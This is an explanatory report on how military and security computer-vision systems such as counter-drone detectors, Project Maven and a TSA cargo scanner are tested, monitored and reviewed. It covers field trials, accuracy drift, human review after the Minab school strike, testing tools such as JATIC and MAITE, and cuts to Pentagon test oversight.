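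Another part of the call is for a weapon that can hit a drone crossing at 7 metres a second, at a range of 50 to 200 metres. A bullet averaging 800 metres a second takes a quarter of a second to cover 200 metres, and the drone moves 1.75 metres in that time. Besides drawing an accurate box around the drone, the system must therefore estimate its distance and speed well enough to aim ahead of it.

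The Defense Innovation Unit wants the target-recognition software to cope with cluttered backgrounds, muzzle flash, gun shake and vehicle vibration. If the software fails, the turret must still work as well as it did before. A human must stay in the loop, and the work ends with a live-fire trial. A field trial can check all of these requirements, most of which can't be checked with stored images.

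Like the 85 per cent requirement for detecting boats, though, the call is incomplete. It doesn't say how often the system must detect a drone at 600 metres, so a vendor whose software did so once in ten attempts could claim success. It asks vendors to minimise false positives but sets no limit on them. Similar questions apply to a test that the Army announced in June. Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones*, reports that the Army successfully tested software for vehicle-mounted weapons at Aberdeen Proving Ground, with both the vehicle and the drone moving. To judge that result, a buyer would want to know the distances, speeds and number of attempts.

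### Testing a parcel scanner without explosives

Some field trials cannot include the thing the system is supposed to find. From January 2020 to April 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration tested an air cargo scanner that makes a three-dimensional X-ray image of each parcel and uses a computer to examine the image for signs of explosives. Officials couldn't put live explosives in working cargo depots, so they checked image quality with a test kit from the scanner's manufacturer and compared the results with those from earlier laboratory tests with real explosives.

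The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the trial in 2021 and found, in *Air Cargo Security*, that the trial did not fully meet three of five key practices for designing and evaluating such a test. TSA had set goals and chosen metrics but had not collected the data needed to determine how often the scanner would detect a threat in the field.

In the laboratory, the scanner detected enough explosives and produced good images, so TSA took good images in the field as evidence that it still detected enough explosives. That inference holds only if anything that reduces detection also reduces the kit's score. The scanner would miss more bombs with no change in the score if parcels in the depot were more densely packed than those in the laboratory, or if someone had raised the software's alarm threshold to keep the belt moving.

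TSA officials told GAO that they had not validated the test kit because the Transportation Security Laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but the laboratory's officials said they do not certify test kits. TSA also had not collected the kit's underlying measurements, so it could not have analysed them later.

The kit might still have been a good substitute for live explosives. The laboratory could have checked this by deliberately degrading the scanner in many ways and measuring both the kit's score and the detection of live explosives each time. If a fault lowered detection but not the score, the kit could not be relied on to reveal that fault. GAO recommended testing with either live explosives or an independently validated alternative, with error margins and pass marks for each measurement. TSA's parent department agreed. By November 2022, TSA was developing an independent kit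 for daily checks of baggage scanners and planned to use it on the cargo scanner too. GAO still listed its recommendations as open in its updates from that month and early 2023.

### Models that did worse in new conditions

The best-known military example of a model failing outside its original conditions is a test of an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data.

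Later retellings have made the story more dramatic. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, which Air Force Times also carried, says the 25 per cent figure came from "real conditions". Defense One's account describes a test and does not mention operational use. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the poor performance.

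Project Maven, which the Pentagon began to find objects in drone footage, has the longest public record, though its figures are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into the first combat trials. A 2024 Bloomberg report put Maven at about 60 per cent and human analysts at 84 per cent. Livingstone describes the Bloomberg figures as overall accuracy in identifying objects and adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A summary on Nordot, a news-distribution site, says the figures are for identifying a tank, and gives 30 per cent for snow.

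The drop from 80 to 60 per cent does not show that Maven got worse, because the objects, sensors and places were probably different. None of these accounts defines accuracy or gives the number of images. They also give no human score for snow, so they don't show how much of the drop in snow was due to the model and how much to harder images. If analysts also fell to 40 per cent in snow, the model's decline relative to theirs would be smaller than the headline suggests.

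According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Wrecked tanks are also hard to label, because a model that correctly identifies one as a tank could lead a crew to waste a missile on it. In 2021 and 2022, the Pentagon cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

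Ukrainian developers report similar trouble with hidden targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives where targets are in the open. The figure is one developer's estimate, but it comes from use against an enemy who is trying to hide.

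Vision models have improved greatly since 2024, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer Maven figures as of early December 2026. The existing figures are therefore a poor guide to how accurate Maven is today, but they are still good evidence that weather and camouflage can ruin a model's performance.

### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson describes how Maven's leaders expanded it from a vision model into a digital map of the battlefield that combines many sources. On the first day of the war with Iran, 28 February 2026, US forces used this wider system, the Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the campaign reached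 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

These numbers measure speed. To judge whether the targets were correct, an official needs other records, such as how many strikes hit what the planners believed was there. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) argues that no evidence shows Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, which is a fair challenge to its advocates. But a rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven would not show that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes, the kinds of target and the rules for approving them can change at the same time. A fair comparison would need civilian deaths per strike for similar targets, with and without the system.

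On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who described it anonymously. According to their account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and an intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said staff fed that entry into Maven with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

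Satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

No public account establishes that a vision model misidentified the school, or that anyone had run one on recent images of the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting also does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Lawfare noted that some people suspected Anthropic's Claude. Claude is a language model that, according to Livingstone, ranks targets within Maven, which is a different job from recognising buildings in pictures. The officials describe an old record that nobody corrected, a rushed plan and too much reliance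 on the software.

A higher detection score would not have prevented this failure, because a detector can find a building correctly while the database still has the wrong name for it. A model that compares old and new images might have helped by flagging the walls and the playground, and an automatic check against public maps could help in a similar way. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for checks of that kind.

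Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, already expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to the officials. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has caught some anomalies. To judge it, the Pentagon would also need to know how many outdated entries it misses, which could be measured, for example, by planting known errors in a copy of the database.

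### Monitoring without ground truth

A detector in use produces boxes all day, but nobody labels the images, so the army cannot calculate its accuracy directly. It can run a drift statistic that compares new images with the test images and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The alarm and the accuracy can easily part company:

Accuracy in use = sum over conditions of (share of images in that condition × accuracy in that condition)

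Drift statistics measure changes in the images, not whether the model's answers are right. Suppose 20 per cent of the test images were hazy, and 80 per cent of the images now coming in are. This sets off the drift alarm, but if the detector is right 90 per cent of the time in both clear air and haze, its accuracy is still 90 per cent.

The opposite case, in which a detector fails without setting off the alarm, is more dangerous. Suppose missile launchers appear in 5 per cent of images, and the enemy covers them with a new kind of netting. Accuracy on those images falls from 90 to 20 per cent, but overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 86.5 per cent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and because only 5 per cent of images have changed, the true gap cannot exceed 0.05. A gap of that size is statistically significant at the 5 per cent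 level only with about 1,500 independent images in each set. The detector could therefore miss most of the launchers for some time before the alarm sounded.

Accuracy can fall even when the images haven't changed. If an army starts moving ammunition in ordinary civilian lorries, the lorries look the same but the correct answer changes. The Minab database entry became wrong in a related way, because the site's use changed while its label stayed the same.

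A monitor that tracks the model's confidence is reliable only if the model is well calibrated. In the Air Force test, such a monitor would have estimated accuracy at 90 per cent when actual accuracy was about 25 per cent, and it would not have raised an alarm.

Human corrections are a better source, but they usually measure precision and not recall. If analysts check 1,000 of a detector's boxes and confirm that 900 contain vehicles, precision is 90 per cent. Recall is also 90 per cent if the detector missed 100 vehicles, but only 50 per cent if it missed 900. The record of checked boxes would be the same in both cases.

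To estimate recall, the army needs a set of vehicles that it found without the detector. If patrols report 50 vehicles in areas the drone has filmed, and the detector marked 40 of them, estimated recall is 80 per cent. The estimate assumes that the patrols and the detector miss vehicles independently. Good camouflage hides a vehicle from both, so the true figure is probably lower. Analysts can also label a random sample of frames without seeing the detector's boxes, but if only one frame in 100 contains a vehicle, a sample of 200 will include about two frames with vehicles, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

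Testers can also plant targets, such as the army's own vehicles fitted with trackers, or dummy weapons in bags. This gives them ground truth at regular intervals. As with TSA's kit, it works only if whatever makes the model miss real targets also makes it miss the planted ones.

### Whether human review catches errors

The public evidence on having a human make the final decision consists mostly of cases in which it was not enough, although militaries often cite this safeguard in response to doubts about a model. In the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The American crew acted on the system's recommendation and killed both airmen, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts. A British inquiry blamed several causes, including the way the system classified targets and the rules for firing.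 The case shows how people treat a machine's advice, but it is not evidence about vision models because the Patriot relies on radar.

The Minab site passed through a targeting process that, by US doctrine, has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers. Retired general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If so, having a human make that decision did not prevent the strike. Defense Secretary Hegseth's staff cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

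Processing targets faster makes them harder to check properly. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that language models raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. Twenty review teams working around the clock would have 29 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than six minutes at 5,000. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Kane and Chaudhry add that research has documented automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation.

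These cases don't show how often review fails, because when an analyst rejects a false box, there is no incident for newspapers to report. They also don't show that a model would do better alone. In the 2024 Maven figures, the human analysts were more accurate than the model.

Review helps more when people and the model make different mistakes. If 10 of every 100 boxes are wrong and reviewers catch eight, two get through. In snow, where the picture is as poor for the analyst as for the model, reviewers might catch only three, and seven would get through. Reviewers who only check boxes also can't catch a vehicle the detector missed, because it has no box.

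An army can measure how often its own crews catch a detector's errors. During an exercise, testers could add 50 false boxes to the video and count how many the crew rejects. If the crew rejects 30, it catches about 60 per cent of such errors, with a confidence interval of 46 to 72 per cent. The false boxes should resemble the detector's real mistakes, and the crew should face its normal workload, because a reviewer who has ten minutes per target may catch errors that they would miss in one minute.

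## Who tests for governments, and with what software

An army needs people who know how to run tests such as planting false boxes in its crews' video or filming 200 vehicles from a new height. It can train its own staff, use a public laboratory or hire a company. The choice affects who sees the images, who reads the results and who profits if the model passes.

### Types of evaluator

Some government offices run tests themselves, while others mainly help testers elsewhere. CDAO's assurance division writes guidance, develops software and assesses particular programmes. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, a 2024 CDAO briefing, sets the goal of getting testers without machine-learning expertise to "an ~80-90% solution". *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes Bailo, a program that Britain's signals intelligence agency,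 GCHQ, built and released to the public. Bailo stores models with their documentation, and each entry goes through a technical review and a policy review.

Public laboratories such as NIST and NPL test with hidden images and repeatable procedures, and they do not compete with the vendors they test. They may still need help from private companies. According to Karner and colleagues, NPL subcontracted one for its work on live face recognition.

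Contractors build the test software or run the test sites. In November 2024, Kitware announced a one-year, $2.2 million award to continue work on NRTK and on XAITK, a toolkit for making saliency maps (Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024)). Both are free to download, so the government is paying for engineers' time, not licences. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* describes another contractor's work for JATIC, on a platform that stores data and models and tracks experiments. In Britain, the defence company QinetiQ tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a long-term agreement.

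Specialist firms test other companies' models and often sell their own testing software. CalypsoAI, Advai and Resaro have each described work on vision models.

### Three specialist firms

The US Department of Homeland Security's Screening at Speed programme plans to use AI to help examine airport baggage faster. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the department used CalypsoAI's VESPR Validate software to check that the AI models were reliable and could withstand attacks. The software needs only a subset of a model's training data, and it runs the model through attacks and simulated operating conditions.

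The account relies on an interview with CalypsoAI's chief executive. It doesn't include detection rates, false-alarm rates or numbers of bags, or show whether the department rejected or changed a model because of the tests. CalypsoAI has since moved away from this kind of work. In September 2025, the network-security company F5 announced that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, mainly for software that attacks and guards generative AI. An agency that had built its procedures around VESPR Validate would need to check whether anyone still maintains it.

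Advai, the British company that developed deceptive patterns with Dstl, also tests object detectors for the security industry. The OECD's *Advai*, an entry in an international catalogue of AI tools, describes the method. Testers change the camera noise, lighting and rotation of images, then search for the small alterations that most reduce the detector's performance. According to the entry, the method cannot cover every attack, making a model more resilient may lower its accuracy, and clients need a new assessment after each update. The entry does not name any clients or give scores.

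Advai also presents deliberate attacks as a reliable way to assess robustness to natural conditions, which is only partly right. An attack can expose a weakness that fog might also trigger, but an army deciding whether to fly in fog also needs to know how far recall falls, and measuring that requires foggy images.

Resaro, a Singapore-based company, tested face recognition systems that run on small devices near the camera instead of on a server. It built its own test images to imitate the client's conditions and included presentation attacks, in which someone holds up a photograph or wears a mask to fool the camera. According to the OECD's *Resaro's Performance and Robustness Evaluation* (2024), Resaro also measured how much computing each system needed and looked for the causes of misses and false alarms.

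The client could not answer its question from NIST's results, because standard benchmarks are designed for powerful servers and some vendors do not sell the algorithm they sent to NIST. Computing speed can matter as much as accuracy here. If a person is in view for two seconds and the camera records 25 frames a second, a fast system can process 50 frames. A device that handles five frames a second can process only ten, and the person may not face the camera in any of them. Resaro found a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but the published account does not name the vendors or give their scores, so another buyer would have to pay to repeat the test.

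Resaro has also worked on detecting drones. Anaudov, Chua and colleagues propose in *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment* that armed forces build their own reference collections of visible-light and infrared images, define which targets count as hard to detect, and set go/no-go criteria before deployment. They argue that public benchmarks often have little relevance to a particular counter-drone system, and that designing a new test for each system costs too much. Allies could also compare results more easily if they used the same framework.

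Most of this information comes from the firms themselves, and the OECD's catalogue invites companies to submit their own cases. The information is therefore a fair guide to what the firms offer, but weak evidence of how well they do it. A government could check by giving the firms a mix of sound models and models with deliberate faults. For example, it could train one detector without any snowy images and another to rely on aiming marks in the corner of the picture. It could then record which firms find the faults and how many faults they report in the sound models.

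### MAITE and checkmaite

Before JATIC, Pentagon programmes often built their own test tools, which seldom worked together. One tool might define a bounding box by two corners, and another by its centre, width and height. Connecting five models to four tools could take 20 separate converters, or nine if each model and tool had one converter to a common format.

That common form is MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five kinds of component:

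| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies each image with its labels and other recorded facts |
| DataLoader | Groups the images into batches |
| Augmentation | Changes a batch, for example by adding haze |
| Model | Takes a batch of images and returns predictions |
| Metric | Compares the predictions with the ground truth |

To work with MAITE, a vendor's detector needs only one function that accepts images and returns predictions, and a record with the model's name, according to an MIT Lincoln Laboratory tutorial. The vendor does not have to reveal how the model works.

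A program can check that each component has the right functions and data types, but it can't check what the data mean. Suppose class 3 is "truck" in the dataset and "bus" in the model. Both labels are whole numbers, so the software accepts them, but the model's score drops sharply because correct answers are marked wrong. Colour order can cause a less obvious error, because some programs store an image as red, green and blue, and others as blue, green and red. A detector that receives the wrong order may still find most vehicles, so the tester could mistake the lower score for a weakness in the model.

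MAITE also has no standard for recording how a test was set up, which is one of the gaps that checkmaite helps to fill. OpenTeams, which develops checkmaite, describes it in *Checkmaite Documentation* as software for running JATIC's tools on classifiers and object detectors, through a web page or code. A tester who uses the web page doesn't have to know the separate tools.

OpenTeams' *Running checkmaite interactively* describes how a tester chooses between evaluating a model and analysing a dataset, selects tools and settings, picks the model and images, and clicks "Run analysis". For a model, the tools are MAITE for ordinary scores, NRTK for degraded images and XAITK for saliency maps. For a dataset, DataEval checks for duplicates, giveaways and shifts, and estimates the lowest achievable error. checkmaite then writes a report and shows the settings as text that a colleague can load to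 repeat the test. An optional store, described in OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, keeps results so that testers can compare runs.

The simplicity has drawbacks. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite (API) Conventions* lists six detectors that checkmaite supports or will support without extra code. All are versions of Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet, which date from 2015 to 2017. A vendor with a newer detector has to write code to connect it to checkmaite. The conventions also require ground-truth boxes to have whole-number coordinates. Rounding can move a box by up to half a pixel in each direction. This hardly matters for a large truck, but for a vehicle 10 pixels wide it can lower the IoU of a perfect detection to 0.82, enough to fail the strictest cut-offs in mAP@50:95.

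checkmaite's metrics do not guarantee a separate score for each image either, so testers should save every prediction if they plan to resample by clip or compare two models image by image.

### One test run

The tutorial by RichardWebster and Veenhuis follows a run from start to finish. A tester has to decide whether a detector is ready for a drone that will fly in haze and rain. The run uses code instead of checkmaite's web page, but the parts are the same:

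1. The tester takes one photograph from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and runs the small detector YOLO11n on it. The model finds five people, 15 cars, two trucks and a motorcycle. These 23 detections serve as the ground truth.
2. The tester puts the model, the image and the metric, mAP@50, into MAITE's form.
3. As a check, the tester runs everything with haze set to zero. The score is 1.0, as it should be when nothing has changed.
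4. The software repeats the run at 30 haze settings from 0 to 2.7 and plots the scores.
5. The tester replaces haze with water droplets on the lens, at 15 settings from none to 275 drops. Nothing else has to change.

In haze, the score fell in nearly a straight line and reached zero at a setting of about 2.5. The suggested wording for a test report is that the model handles light haze, loses small and background objects at about 1.0, and needs further training or other help above 1.5. With droplets, the score changed more erratically because it depended on where each drop landed, so the presenters advise repeating the test with several random arrangements.

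The run is useful for learning the procedure, but its results would not be a sound basis for a decision. RichardWebster and Veenhuis use one image to keep the lesson short, and they tell testers to use a more representative set. The scores also measure only how stable the detector's output is, as in NRTK's other demonstration.

The single motorcycle also has a large effect on the score because mAP gives each of the four classes the same weight. If haze hides only the motorcycle, mAP drops from 1.0 to 0.75, although the model still finds 22 of the 23 objects. Missing three of the 15 cars would lower it by only about 0.05. The tutorial also measures precision at 11 levels of recall, while COCO uses 101, which is another reason not to compare the tutorial's scores with published ones.

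One of the tutorial's explanations does not match its code. RichardWebster and Veenhuis say background objects were lost early because a depth map made the haze thickest near the horizon. But the printed code never passes a depth map to the haze function, so the software treats the scene as a flat plane. Distant objects may instead have been lost first because they were small. MAITE can't prevent such mistakes, but it makes them easier to find because anyone can rerun the code.

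To make a real decision, the army would need several hundred independent images labelled by people, and NRTK settings that match its own camera. The same software can handle both, so most of the extra work is collecting and labelling the images.

checkmaite's cleaning tutorial produces a finished report from a dataset of four photographs. A report on 4,000 photographs could have the same layout, so an official reading an automatic report should check the number of images before looking at the charts.

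### JATIC in late 2026

JATIC appears to be continuing, although the office that runs it has changed substantially. OpenTeams lists JATIC's funding period as fiscal years 2023 to 2029. Developers released new versions of JATIC's tools in 2026, and CDAO's resource page still listed the programme in July.

CDAO lost staff and status in 2025. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* reports that CDAO eliminated its technology directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official said the effect on CDAO's mission would be minimal because the other directorates each had technical staff. In August the Pentagon placed CDAO under its research and engineering chief. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that the move followed a wave of departures among senior leaders and technical staff.

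In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The department said that existing programmes, open calls for proposals and partnerships would continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. This presumably includes JATIC, though JATIC does not appear in the article.

Continued development of the tools does not show that they are widely used. In 2024, Kitware said its goals for the next phase included getting the tools into operational settings and increasing their use across the Pentagon. In *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools*, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, invites graduate students to try the tools on vision models and judge how usable and consistent the tools are. A better measure of success would be how many fielding decisions relied on JATIC's results and how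 often those results agreed with later field trials.

### How governments buy testing

In February 2022, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which later became part of CDAO, announced blanket purchase agreements with 79 vendors of AI testing, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large. Each award could be worth up to $15 million. Such agreements approve sellers and terms in advance so that agencies can place orders later. Being on the list therefore does not show that a company has tested anything for the government.

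Any federal agency can use the agreements. CDAO's leaflet for buyers, *Test and Evaluation Services*, lists test software, labelled data, analysis of a model's output, and tests of algorithms, whole systems and users. It gives an expected order time of less than 90 days. An agency could buy a test of a vehicle detector this way, although the leaflet is not specific to computer vision.

Britain's AI Model Arena is more directly useful for vision, because object detection is one of its example tasks. Advai runs it for the Ministry of Defence's AI centre, which launched it in November 2025. Fawcett (2025) explains in *The AI Model Arena* that Advai designs tests with the customer before vendors submit trained models through a common interface. Every model undergoes the same tests in normal conditions, in unusual conditions and under attack, and the scores appear on a secure dashboard with live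 rankings.

Fawcett, writing on Advai's own website, says that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. That is plausible for tests on stored images, where each extra model mostly needs computer time. But a pilot can also include the drone, its radio link and its crew, and Karner and colleagues note that such competitions have difficulty testing AI built into a larger platform. The Arena is therefore better suited to choosing detectors for a flight trial than to replacing the trial.

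Fawcett also lists detailed feedback to developers as a benefit. Vendors can use that feedback together with live rankings to tune their models to the test, so the ministry would need separate images for the final choice.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system to test AI models as they come out. The effort is called Mystic Depot, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. It consists of a "harness", the software that connects to a model and runs the tests, and a method for creating benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The benchmarks must resist gaming and include clear scoring rules.

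The system is supposed to work with any developer's AI, which could include vision models, but the published requirements refer to AI agents and "adversarial prompts", so language models seem to be the main concern. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that testers should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, a requirement that would be very useful for detectors too. If an analyst finds 84 per cent of vehicles without a detector and 83 per cent with one, the army has no reason to buy the detector to improve accuracy, however high its mAP.

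### What a British study found

In a recent study for the Alan Turing Institute, Karner and colleagues describe this market in British defence, intelligence and policing. They reviewed government documents and held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025.

Interviews showed large differences between organisations. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few outside testers, so they built their own teams and now use outside tools only for specialised tasks. One interviewee said defence has "pockets of excellence", but others called its AI capabilities immature. Police forces have less standardised procedures and tend to return to the same few companies that already have security clearance.

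Government bodies want outside testers mainly because they lack skilled staff, money and time. They also distrust what vendors claim about their own products, and interviewees compared such claims to marking one's own homework. Some interviewees thought hiring a tester would be cheaper than building a test centre, at least at first.

Good testing is scarce partly because testers often cannot see the training data or learn exactly how the customer will use the model. No certification scheme shows buyers which testers are competent. Small firms hesitate to invest when a contract may end after the pilot. Some testing companies also specialise in the most advanced general-purpose AI, while defence needs tests of many other systems, such as older vehicle detectors.

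Fifteen interviews can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. Even if 12 of 15 randomly chosen officials had complained about a lack of skills, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all officials with that complaint would run from 55 to 93 per cent. Karner and colleagues did not choose at random; they selected their interviewees deliberately. Some interviewees sell testing and would benefit from more demand for it. The study covers all kinds of AI and did not measure whether outside testers find more faults than in-house ones or charge less for the same work.

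AI assurance contributed an estimated £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024, and one projection reaches £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Both figures cover the whole economy and include consulting and training, so they are of almost no use for estimating the demand for testing military vision models.

### Who is independent of whom

A third-party evaluator neither built the model nor will operate it, which rules out the most obvious conflict of interest but not others. A tester paid by the vendor may want to be hired again. If the army pays instead, the tester has less reason to please the vendor, but the officer who signs the contract may have a deadline for fielding the drone that uses the model. It is safer for an office with no stake in the schedule to hire the tester and receive the full report at the same time as the programme does.

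Roles can overlap, as they do at Kitware, which develops NRTK for the Pentagon and also builds vision models for image classification and object detection. Kitware presents its model-building experience as a strength, and it probably is, because people who build detectors know how they fail. But if a programme used NRTK to compare a Kitware detector with a rival's, the rival could reasonably object. Kitware also develops attacks for SABER and test software for AIQ, so one wrong assumption at the company could affect several kinds of evidence.

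Open-source code removes part of this problem, because a rival can inspect NRTK, rerun the test and show that a blur setting is wrong. It can't do the same for choices outside the code, such as which 300 images to use and how thick to make the haze. A programme could have someone other than Kitware make those choices before any vendor submits a model.

Firms that both find faults and recommend repairs have a different conflict of interest. For example, Advai may suggest adding synthetic foggy images to a client's training data. If it later retests the model, it is also judging its own advice. Another team should run the retest, preferably on images of real fog.

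The right to publish also affects how useful a test is. NIST names vendors and publishes their error rates, so a poor result can lose a vendor sales everywhere. In the published Resaro and Advai cases, a vendor with a poor detector could offer it to another agency that didn't know about the result. Armed forces that keep their results secret could still share them among cleared offices, but officials told Karner and colleagues that this often doesn't happen and that they don't know what other parts of government have learned.

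### Outside testers or in-house staff

Outside testers are available now, pay to recruit and train their own specialists, and bring methods that an agency may not have thought of. Agency staff, however, already have clearance, know how crews will use the model, and remain after a contract ends. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article on the website of techUK, a technology trade body, argues that a country that cannot evaluate its own systems depends on what vendors tell it. The article counts more than 400 AI initiatives in the Ministry of Defence and calls testing capacity fragmented and under-resourced.

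That argument supports national capacity, which could include private British firms, more clearly than it supports government staff. But even an agency that hires outsiders for most of the work needs enough expertise of its own to notice that a tester's 10,000 frames came from 20 clips, or that the threshold in the report is one the crews will never use.

One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees proposed dividing the work so that this expertise stays inside government. Officials would set the criteria and pass marks, suppliers would arrange tests against them, and the government, or a third party acting for it, would then check the system. For the vehicle detector, the army might specify the classes, object sizes and false-alarm limit, and keep 200 recent images that no supplier has seen. A small team could score the model on those images within a day. A specialist firm could design new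 camouflage attacks, which takes rarer skills.

### Less oversight at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has meanwhile cut back one of its main internal oversight bodies, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee the armed services' operational tests and report on them independently. On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support.

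Hegseth wrote in his memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that so small a staff might not be able to oversee important programmes properly. The services still run their own operational tests, but the service that runs a test usually also wants the weapon, and about half as many people are now available to question its methods.

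In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy created a Barrier Removal Board. It can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that do not come from statute, as Kane and Chaudhry describe. The board cannot waive the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons programmes before full production. But much of the detailed work on AI, such as retesting a model after retraining, rests on the department's own policies and guidance. Testing for a detector that arrives as a software update for a small drone may therefore have less legal protection than testing for a new fighter aircraft.

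The government argues that slow procedures keep useful technology from troops. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the Iran campaign was proving the power of AI in real conflict and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users. Without error rates, the campaign did not show that less testing was safe.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but object that the Pentagon removed them without building the staff and test facilities to replace them. On 1 May 2026, for example, it raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, with no matching growth in its ability to evaluate their models. The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign the work to an office or fund it.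 They also argue that haste can defeat its own purpose, because crews will avoid a system if nobody has established how it fails.

Their criticism is mainly about generative AI, and the strategy's demand to deploy new models within 30 days of release applies to the most advanced generative models. The waiver power is broader and could also affect vision models. If a vendor retrains the vehicle detector to work at dusk, the board might let the army skip repeating the noon tests. That could save a few weeks and do no harm if the new version is sound. But if retraining has made the detector worse at noon, crews will be the first to find out. A public list of waived tests, with the reason for each and the system's later record, would let Congress judge how often skipping tests saves time without causing harm.
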